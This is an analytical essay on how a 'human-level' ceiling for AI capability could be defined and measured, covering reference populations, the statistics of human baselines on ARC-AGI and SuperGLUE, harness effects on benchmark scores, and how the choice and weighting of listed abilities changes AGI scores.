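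A pool can be strong even if its members are ordinary. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online attempted each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, with three tries each. The average score on this kind of puzzle was about 64%, but at least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles. The arithmetic explains most of the difference. If each person solves a puzzle with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ people solves it is

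$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.64$, this is 87% for two people, 99.4% for five and over 99.99% for ten. The observed 98.8% is a little lower, presumably because some puzzles are hard for nearly everyone. A ceiling set at what "humans" can do would have to state how many humans, since each person added to the panel raises the ceiling.

The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 also results from the selection rule. Chollet and colleagues dropped any puzzle that fewer than two participants had at least partly solved. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, kept all 200 of its puzzles. People averaged 69%, and 96% of the puzzles had at least two solvers. One of the other eight depended on Kepler's second law, which only one of the six participants knew and used. With a pool of six, too small to represent all experts, a two-person rule would put that puzzle outside human ability, even though physics students learn the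 law.

Expertise matters less on the ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues asked participants about their occupation, programming skill and mathematical background, and none of these was clearly related to success. A panel of engineers would probably set roughly the same bar as a panel drawn from the public, whereas the two panels would differ greatly on a test of organic chemistry.

### Why hardly anyone is above average at everything

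A system above the human median in all ten faculties sounds like a slightly better than average person. Very few people fit that description. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median in each, and the chance of being above it in all of them would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

Human abilities do go together, so this is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. Scores like this can be built from eleven independent standard normal numbers, $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_{10}$, by setting a person's score in ability $i$ to

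$$X_i = \frac{Z_i - Z_0}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each $X_i$ has variance 1, and any two have correlation 0.5 because they share $Z_0$. The median of each score is zero, so a person is above the median in ability $i$ exactly when $Z_i$ is greater than $Z_0$. They are above the median in all ten abilities exactly when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

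Of every 11 people, one is above the median in every ability and, by symmetry, one is below it in every ability. The other nine are above it in some abilities and below it in others. A rule that forbade any ability above the human median would therefore exclude 10 people in 11.

Higher percentiles need numerical integration. If $z$ is the z-score of the chosen percentile, the share of people who exceed it in all ten abilities is

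$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(u)\,\Phi\!\left(u-\sqrt{2}\,z\right)^{10} du,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results, along with the share of people who would break a ceiling at that percentile by exceeding it in at least one ability.

| Percentile | Above it in all ten, unrelated abilities | Above it in all ten, correlation 0.5 | Above it in at least one, unrelated abilities | Above it in at least one, correlation 0.5 |
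|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 90th | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 | 65% | 40% |
| 99th | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 7% |

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the sample median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but a system exactly at the median in all ten would equal or beat only 1 person in 11 in every faculty at once. Their remark that a system at the 99th percentile can match almost anyone is much closer to the truth, since such a system would equal or beat about 93% of people in every faculty at once.

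Choosing one percentile as the ceiling for every ability is therefore difficult. If the ceiling is the median, nearly everyone would exceed it in at least one ability. If it is the 99th percentile, most people would stay within it, but so would a system at the 99th percentile in everything, a combination found in about one person in 100,000. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Specialised skills such as law and chemistry are probably less closely related than that, because few people have time to train in both, so the true figures for those skills would be nearer to the columns for unrelated abilities.

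### Has AI already reached the human level?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They objected to the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the tasks a human can do. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, a blog post, summarises their objection by asking which human the definition refers to. If it refers to a composite of all experts, no individual human qualifies as generally intelligent either.

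Chen and his co-authors instead define general intelligence as breadth across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for the university, they do not require perfection, because few people know even their own specialty perfectly, or mastery of every task, because nobody has it. Nor do they require a system to work like a human brain, exceed human ability or have a body. Their example for the last point is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

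They judge AI systems by three tiers of evidence, which they think is also how people judge each other. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, a separate team at the university found that judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They conclude that leading language models meet the lower two tiers, and that models are generally intelligent "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence". If the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, there may now be some evidence for the superhuman tier, though a mathematician did part of that work.

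The argument defeats the demand for a composite expert, as the calculation about ten abilities suggests it should. It is less convincing when a system lacks an ability that most adults have, such as keeping a week-long project on track. A physicist's inability to play the violin is not comparable, because most people cannot play it either.

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, makes that kind of failure central to his argument, although he was not replying to the *Nature* article. He compares AI with skilled humans because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. He accepts that AI systems were already superhuman at reading and recalling information, and at expert level on coding tasks that take several hours. But he lists things they did worse than almost all humans, such as managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, running a vending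 machine while someone tries to cheat them, and learning from experience over long periods. He concludes that current AI is impressively general but not yet AGI.

Todd wrote his list when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 have probably made part of it out of date, though not the vending machine entry, but its reasoning still holds. If a system does worse than almost everyone or better than everyone, the choice of reference population doesn't change whether it reaches human level. The choice matters only for scores in between.

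Todd also thinks the human level is worth marking because an AI that could do almost everything a person can could act as an independent agent, more like additional workers or even a new species, and could do the research that improves AI itself. An AI with a narrower range of abilities than people would remain a tool that makes them more productive. Because this reasoning depends mainly on breadth, it gives a reason to watch for a system that has lost its last weaknesses, but no particular reason to limit one that is far above people at a few tasks.

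Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a direct reply in *Nature*. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the original idea of AGI, which required flexible competence in new situations. They argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of such competence, because developers can train systems on the benchmarks or on similar material. They also argue that the same output can come from different processes. For example, people and language models often reached the same verdict when rating the reliability of news sources, but when evidence was thin, people became less confident while the models stayed confident.

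That last finding matters for a ceiling even if one rejects the rest of their case. A test that records only the verdict would put the models and the people at the same level and miss a difference that could do harm wherever the models make decisions. The objection supports Leahy's rule that a system should solve problems the way humans do. It does not help with choosing a reference population, because a different population would still be measured by its verdicts.

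Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* criticizes the assumption, which it attributes to the *Nature* authors, that outputs are enough to judge intelligence, and calls instead for clear descriptions of what machines do. A ceiling needs such descriptions because a system's ability to break into a bank, for example, doesn't depend on whether it really thinks.

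If Chen and his co-authors are right, AI has reached the human level and a ceiling set there already matters, whereas if Todd is right, a system measured by its breadth still has some distance to go. Neither view would make it workable to cap each ability at the typical adult's level, because both sides accept that current systems are far above that level at some tasks.

### How wide is the human range?

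Whether the bar is a typical adult or the best expert matters most where the two are far apart. One measure of that distance is how long AI took to cross it. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, ending in 2017. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts reports about 20 years from beginner to high professional level.

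Computers crossed the human range much faster in image classification. The task in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is to name what a picture shows, with five guesses allowed. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another 3 to pass a trained one.

The ARC puzzles offer a newer case. Chollet and colleagues report that the best scores on ARC-AGI-1 were around 34% until early 2024. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 76%, and 88% with far more computation. In z-scores, AI went from

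$$\frac{34-64.2}{22.8}=-1.32 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{88-64.2}{22.8}=1.04$$

within about a year, or from roughly the bottom tenth of people to the top sixth. The comparison is rough, because the people and the AI systems did not all work on the same puzzles. The higher score was also expensive, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. A later public version of o3 scored only 53% at its medium setting, back below the human mean.

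These times depend on the money and computing power put into each problem as well as the width of the human range, and chess research began on very slow machines. Still, they show how much further progress the choice of population could allow. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best player on record, a span of 2,082 points, or an average of 42 points a year over 49 years. Moving the ceiling from 2500, a strong professional's rating, to the best on record would have allowed another 382 points, or about nine years of progress. On ImageNet, moving it from an untrained person to a trained one would have allowed three years of progress.

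In some fields the range may be narrower still. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that experienced practitioners are not much better than novices in fields that give them too little feedback. He cites a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which court judges, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly, while weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well. The typical adult and the expert may therefore set almost the same bar for predicting which prisoners will reoffend. Sotala also warns against treating a narrow range as a natural limit, since people may not be close to the best possible performance.

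A narrow gap between the best humans and the median professional also causes problems for definitions that use that gap as a unit. AI Futures defines superintelligence as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. In chess, with the best human rated 2882 and the median professional rated 2400 (an invented figure), the threshold would be 2882 + 2 × 482 = 3846. In a field where the best humans are only slightly better than the median professional, a simple statistical formula might pass the threshold.

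A ceiling inside a narrow range is difficult to apply because AI systems improve in steps, and a single release can raise a score by more than the distance between two reference populations. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by 1.49 human standard deviations and passed the human mean. The first model would have been comfortably under a ceiling at the mean, and the second would have broken it. To be sure of staying below the mean with steps of that size, Google would have had to stop with a model that did worse than about 93% of people. In chess, where systems improved by 42 points a year, a small margin below the mean would have been enough.

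## How well is human performance measured?

After a regulator chooses a reference population, someone has to recruit and test members of it. Their score depends on their pay, how much time and practice they get, which tools they may use and how many of them take part. A careless decision about any of these sets the ceiling at the wrong level, even if the regulator chose the right population.

### How testers collect a human baseline

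Research on language shows that many things can go wrong when measuring human performance. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores for two popular benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU). SuperGLUE is a set of ten English tasks, and SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The best systems of the time beat the human score on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and some researchers took this as a sign of superhuman ability.

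Pay for the people tested varied widely. SuperGLUE paid online workers $23.75 an hour for the six tasks it tested itself, but ReCoRD, a task it borrowed, had paid $3.60. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low wage explains part of the gap on ReCoRD, where people scored 91.7 and the best system 96.4. Time pressure may also have affected scores, since SQuAD advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes.

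Selection and practice probably raised other scores. For the six tasks, workers first practised on 30 examples, and only those at or above the median went on to the real test. SuperGLUE's creators then took the majority answer of five workers to each question. If each worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 94\%$$

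of the time. The researchers behind another task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, averaged the scores of individual workers instead and got 80%. A ceiling at a committee's score can therefore be much higher than one at its members' average score.

Mistakes in the answer key can also lower human scores. One SuperGLUE passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key lists "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader loses a point here, while a system trained on thousands of similar questions may have learned patterns that happen to match the key. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not establish whether the systems or people were better.

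They recommended publishing how many people took part, how the researchers found, trained and paid them, and every individual answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, similarly says developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard and found that many of the details it calls for were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three reports.

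### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with unexplained rules on which Fable 5.2 scored 79%, has a much better documented baseline, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved, which was over twenty times ReCoRD's hourly rate. Players received no instructions and had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

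Although the players were well paid, some rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus. The foundation excluded their sessions. Among the remaining attempts, the median failure lasted 5.9 minutes, so many players who failed probably gave up long before the time limit. A larger bonus might have raised the human score.

Ten people tried each game. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them had finished every level, and sent the other games back to their developers. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by construction, as it was for ARC-AGI-2. Many games had six or more successful players, but a game that eight out of ten people failed would also count as solvable by humans.

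The score that AI systems receive uses a different human number. It compares the actions, or moves, that a system needs to finish a level with the actions people needed. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the system's count, the level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

*VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing such games, gives this formula and used the official scorer. The foundation's paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first four and fails the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%.

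The baseline $h$ is the median action count among only the players who finished the level. Suppose four of the ten players finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. With an even number of finishers, the foundation takes the higher of the two middle counts, so $h$ is 40. The finishers score 115%, 115%, 100% and 44%, the other six score nothing, and the average is 37%. The "median human" here is the third-best player of ten. It would have been the sixth-best if all ten had finished, and the second-best if only two had. A ceiling at this baseline would be strictest for AI systems on easy levels and most permissive on hard ones, where it approaches the best player's performance.

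This explains how people can "solve 100%" and still score far less on average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, since its own model had just scored 38.3% on the public games, but the scoring rule makes 48% plausible.

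The baseline has also changed. It was originally the second-best player on each level, but ARC Prize replaced this with the median on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky or unusually efficient run should not define the human level. In the example, the change raises $h$ from 30 to 40, so the score of a system that takes 40 actions rises from 56% to 100%.

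### One model, two scores

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that determines what a model sees at each step, what it remembers and which tools it can use.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort were as follows.

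| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% score also cost less than the 62.7% score, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

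OpenAI had already found the cause in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%.

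The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers why she made her last move. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, which helps when comparing them with each other. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings that any customer can use, but concedes that they create "a potential parity issue" between providers.

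A harness built for particular games can supply much of the solution. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it stayed at 0% on another. Code tools skew the comparison with humans too. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write programs, and for one game it built a maze solver and a model of moving guards, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

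On the Standard harness, Astra would have stayed within a ceiling set at the human baseline, a score of about 100%. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its 98.6% score does not reflect most of that lead because of the scoring caps. Without the caps, a system that used 51.7% fewer actions on every level would score 429%.

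A regulator worried about harm should probably use the highest score from any widely available set-up, since users can add a better harness after a model has been approved. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. If the model may write code, the people it is compared with should be allowed to as well, or the regulator should say openly that the rule compares a machine with tools to people without them.

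### Tasks too long to time

Testing people on short games is cheap, at about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, according to ARC Prize. Long professional tasks cost much more, which probably helps explain why METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, having ten experts each attempt all 31 would cost at least 10 × 31 × 8 × $100 = $248,000.

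METR estimated the other 26 times, and the effect on its time horizons depends on the kind of error. The horizons use a logarithmic scale, so a rough measure of the effect is the average error in the logarithm of the human time. Suppose that each estimate is wrong by a factor of two, too long or too short at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the typical error in the average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{26}\,\ln 2}{31}=0.114,$$

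or about 12%. If instead all 26 estimates are twice as long as the true times, perhaps because the estimators imagined a slower worker, nothing cancels. The average error is then $(26/31)\ln 2 = 0.58$, a factor of 1.8. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would really be 6.7 hours, or about 21 hours if the estimates were half the true times. A ceiling at eight hours of expert work falls between those two figures, so whether Opus 4.6 complied would depend on guesses about how long people take.

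### How uncertainty blurs a pass or fail

Even careful measurements have random error. On BoolQ, the SuperGLUE task of answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. The people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test, which implies that the system answered about 3,300. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score an endless test would give. For the people it is

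$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89\times 0.11}{100}}=3.1\text{ points},$$

and for the system it is about 0.5 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points. The measured gap is 3.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to 9.6. If the system were exactly as good as the people, luck alone would give it a lead this large about one time in seven. Testing people on about 350 questions would have been enough to separate the two.

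That calculation covers the choice of questions. The choice of people adds more error, because a different sample would have a different average. If $n$ people whose scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ set the bar, and a model with success rate $p$ attempts $m$ tasks, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The table gives the chance that a model whose true ability is above the human average passes a ceiling set at that average. It uses the human mean of 64.2% and standard deviation of 22.8% on ARC-AGI-1.

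| Model's true lead over the average person | 10 people, model attempts 100 tasks | 400 people, model attempts 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 28% | 3% |
| 10 points | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 15 points | 4% | under 0.1% |

The standard error is 8.7 points in the small study and 2.7 in the large one. A regulator who wanted no more than a 5% chance of approving a model above the ceiling would have to require a measured score 1.645 standard errors below the human average, which is 14 points in the small study and 4 in the large one. If the regulator instead had to prove a violation with the same confidence, a model could score up to 14 points above the average in the small study and still be allowed. Under that rule, a developer who paid for the baseline would benefit from testing fewer people.

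A larger sample makes a measurement of human performance more precise, but it does not remove other sources of error. If the participants are underpaid, for example, a sample of four hundred still shows only how underpaid people perform. Model scores also vary. TNW reports that OpenAI told Fortune to expect a few percentage points of noise in most evaluations, depending on the model version, the scaffold (the software around the model) and the run.

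Training on similar puzzles can also give a model an advantage over the foundation's players, who saw each game for the first time. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, which the prompt did not mention. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, and it deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

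### People who work with AI

These comparisons mostly assume that people work unaided. Morris and colleagues make the same simplification for their jaggedness index, but note that calculators, search engines and code generators could substantially change both human and model scores.

A ceiling based on people who use the system being tested would be circular. Anyone can copy a system's answer, so people with access to it should do about as well as the system alone, unless they overrule it when it is right. The system could then hardly ever exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling were based on people using the previous system instead, it could rise with each release. Suppose that unaided people score 60, that each release is allowed to match people working with the last one, and that a human partner adds 5 points to whatever a system scores alone. The first release could score up to 60, the second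 65 and the ninth 100. This rule would limit the speed of progress without setting a final level.

An unaided baseline avoids that problem but needs a definition of "unaided". Banning every tool would be artificial, since hardly anyone does accounts without a calculator or a spreadsheet. Conjecture's appeal to society's long experience of people offers some guidance, because those people had reference books, calculators and, more recently, search engines, but not capable AI. A baseline that allows such tools but excludes AI fits that reasoning best. It should also specify a date, as the Forecasting Research Institute does by comparing AI with the professionals of 2025.

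Unaided human performance may become harder to measure. A participant at home can paste a question into a chatbot, and the human baseline then partly measures the chatbot. Supervised sessions like ARC Prize's prevent this, but they cost more and reach fewer people. Years of working with AI may also change what people can do without it. Chess players have improved, but an accountant who has handed routine work to AI may get worse at it.

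A human baseline from a fixed date does not cover tests written later. A regulator who adopts a new test in 2030 would have to measure its baseline on people in 2030. To estimate how people in 2025 would have scored, she could give the same group an old test that has a 2025 baseline. If they score 5 points higher than people did in 2025, she could lower the new baseline by a similar amount. The correction would be rough, because AI might have improved people's mathematics and weakened their writing, and one old test would detect only one of those changes.

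## Which abilities count, and do speed and numbers count among them?

Even a well-run study of human performance covers only the tasks that someone chose to include, so a regulator also needs a list of abilities. She has to decide whether that list should include speed and the number of copies of an AI system running at once, which most people would not call abilities.

### Three kinds of list

In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues compare lists of cognitive abilities, lists of practical skills and records of what people use AI for.

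Lists of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, usually have ten to twenty headings, so a system's whole capability profile fits on one page. Morris and colleagues warn that testers who work from human faculties may overlook skills that people lack. Researchers also have not shown that an AI system with good cognitive scores does well at real tasks. A more serious problem for a ceiling is that the most dangerous skills have no heading of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote one of the best-known cognitive definitions of AGI, define "Pandemic AI" (able to engineer new pathogens that could cause a pandemic) and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately and say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

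Lists of practical skills are closer to both jobs and harms, but they are very long. Morris and colleagues cite O*NET, the United States government's database of occupations, which has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO, which has about 14,000 skills. Testing ten people for an hour on each ESCO skill at $25 an hour would cost $3.5 million, which a government could afford. False positives are a harder problem. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a system that is exactly at human level, a system at that level in every skill will appear to break the ceiling in about 700 of them. The regulator could demand stronger evidence for each violation, but then she would miss more real ones. A shorter list avoids this problem but needs a good reason for each omission.

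Records of how people use AI help policymakers see where it is changing the economy. Morris and colleagues point out that these records lag behind events, since people must adopt a system before anyone can record what they do with it. A ceiling is supposed to take effect before people adopt the system. The records also describe typical customers, so one user planning a cyberattack would hardly show up in them.

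Definitions of AGI also differ in which abilities they count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sorts them by whether they refer to economically valuable work, most human professions, the cognitive abilities of an educated adult, or scientific research from hypothesis to experiment. A list of only research abilities would be narrow, but it might be the most important one for anyone worried about AI systems that improve AI.

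Morris and colleagues favor tracking both individual skills and general ability. AI companies already check for sudden strength in a few dangerous skills under their safety frameworks. But a complex attack needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge at once, so Morris and colleagues expect such attacks to become more likely as AI's weakest abilities improve. A regulator could likewise combine a broad list of cognitive abilities with a short list of dangerous skills.

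### Two recent cognitive lists

In Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues list eight basic cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several faculties at once. The list covers only what a system can accomplish, not how, so a system could satisfy it without following Leahy's rule that systems should solve problems the way humans do.

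Burnell and colleagues also admit that human categories do not fit AI systems perfectly. Some systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, an ability no person has. Language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues include direct text input anyway and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

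Burnell and colleagues' paper shows profiles for three hypothetical systems instead of scoring real models, because good private tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google therefore launched a public competition to build tests when the team announced the framework.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine five-level scales, with the top level being roughly human ability. Two of the scales cover physical abilities (handling objects and controlling robots), which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which cites both the OECD indicators and the Google DeepMind framework,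 is about the missing link between cognitive profiles and real jobs.

### How weights change a score of 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models, and their results show how much the score depends on which abilities are counted. Their definition of AGI uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it from over a century of test results by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each 10% of the total, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI.

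| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
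| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into parts worth a fixed number of points. Mathematics, for example, is worth ten points, two each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 earned all ten. It earned none for storage, which includes remembering a person it met yesterday or a film a user showed it last weekend. People rather than a program judge whether a system can do each kind of task, so two graders could reach different totals for the same model.

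The weights matter as well. If domain $i$ has score $s_i$ out of 10 and weight $w_i$, the total is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{10\sum_i w_i}.$$

Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises GPT-5's score from 57 out of 100 to 86 out of 130, or 66%. Doubling the weights of the three memory domains instead gives 65 out of 130, or 50%. The table shows these and some other reasonable weightings.

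| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics doubled | 35% | 66% |
| Three memory domains doubled | 25% | 50% |
| Three memory domains averaged into one | 29% | 65% |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |
| Physical skills added as an eleventh domain, scored 0 | 25% | 52% |

GPT-5's score varies by 16 points, about half of its 30-point lead over GPT-4. Averaging the three memory domains into one raises GPT-5's score by 8 points, so the number of domains affects how much each ability counts. Burnell and colleagues use one domain for memory and have no separate domain for mathematics. A regulator who chose their list over this one would change the weights even if she counted every domain equally.

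Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Taking the lowest score instead of an average would give GPT-5 zero.

As a ceiling, the score has the same weakness as the AIME, and no choice of weights can fix it. GPT-5 already gets full marks in mathematics, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there, and no system could ever exceed a ceiling set at 100%.

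In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for newer models such as Claude Opus 5. GPT-5 lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning, which includes ARC-style puzzles, and newer models have improved greatly on those puzzles. But if newer models still cannot store new memories, they can score at most 90%.

### Is any list neutral?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that using human abilities as the standard for general intelligence means using a list of one species' specialities. They say that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that people think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

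Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He is far better than other people, but a programmer can now easily write software that beats him, so in their view he is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it. They also mention echolocation, which bats can do and people cannot. They conclude that a definition of AGI based on human abilities is inconsistent, because it calls a limited set of skills general.

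LeCun had already made the point more bluntly on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". According to Webull, an investment platform with a news feed, Hassabis conceded that every real system is specialised to some degree, but argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means performing well at every possible task. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, a brain can learn anything that a computer can compute. As evidence of how broad human intelligence is, he pointed out that people evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess, science and modern engineering.

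Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whatever they could do in theory.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general", since both sides agree that real people are specialised to some extent. A ceiling has to follow Goldfeder and colleagues on this point, because if "human level" included everything a person could learn with unlimited time and memory, it would include everything computable, and no AI system could exceed it. Conjecture also relied on the limits on human time, memory and attention when it argued that society knows how to manage people.

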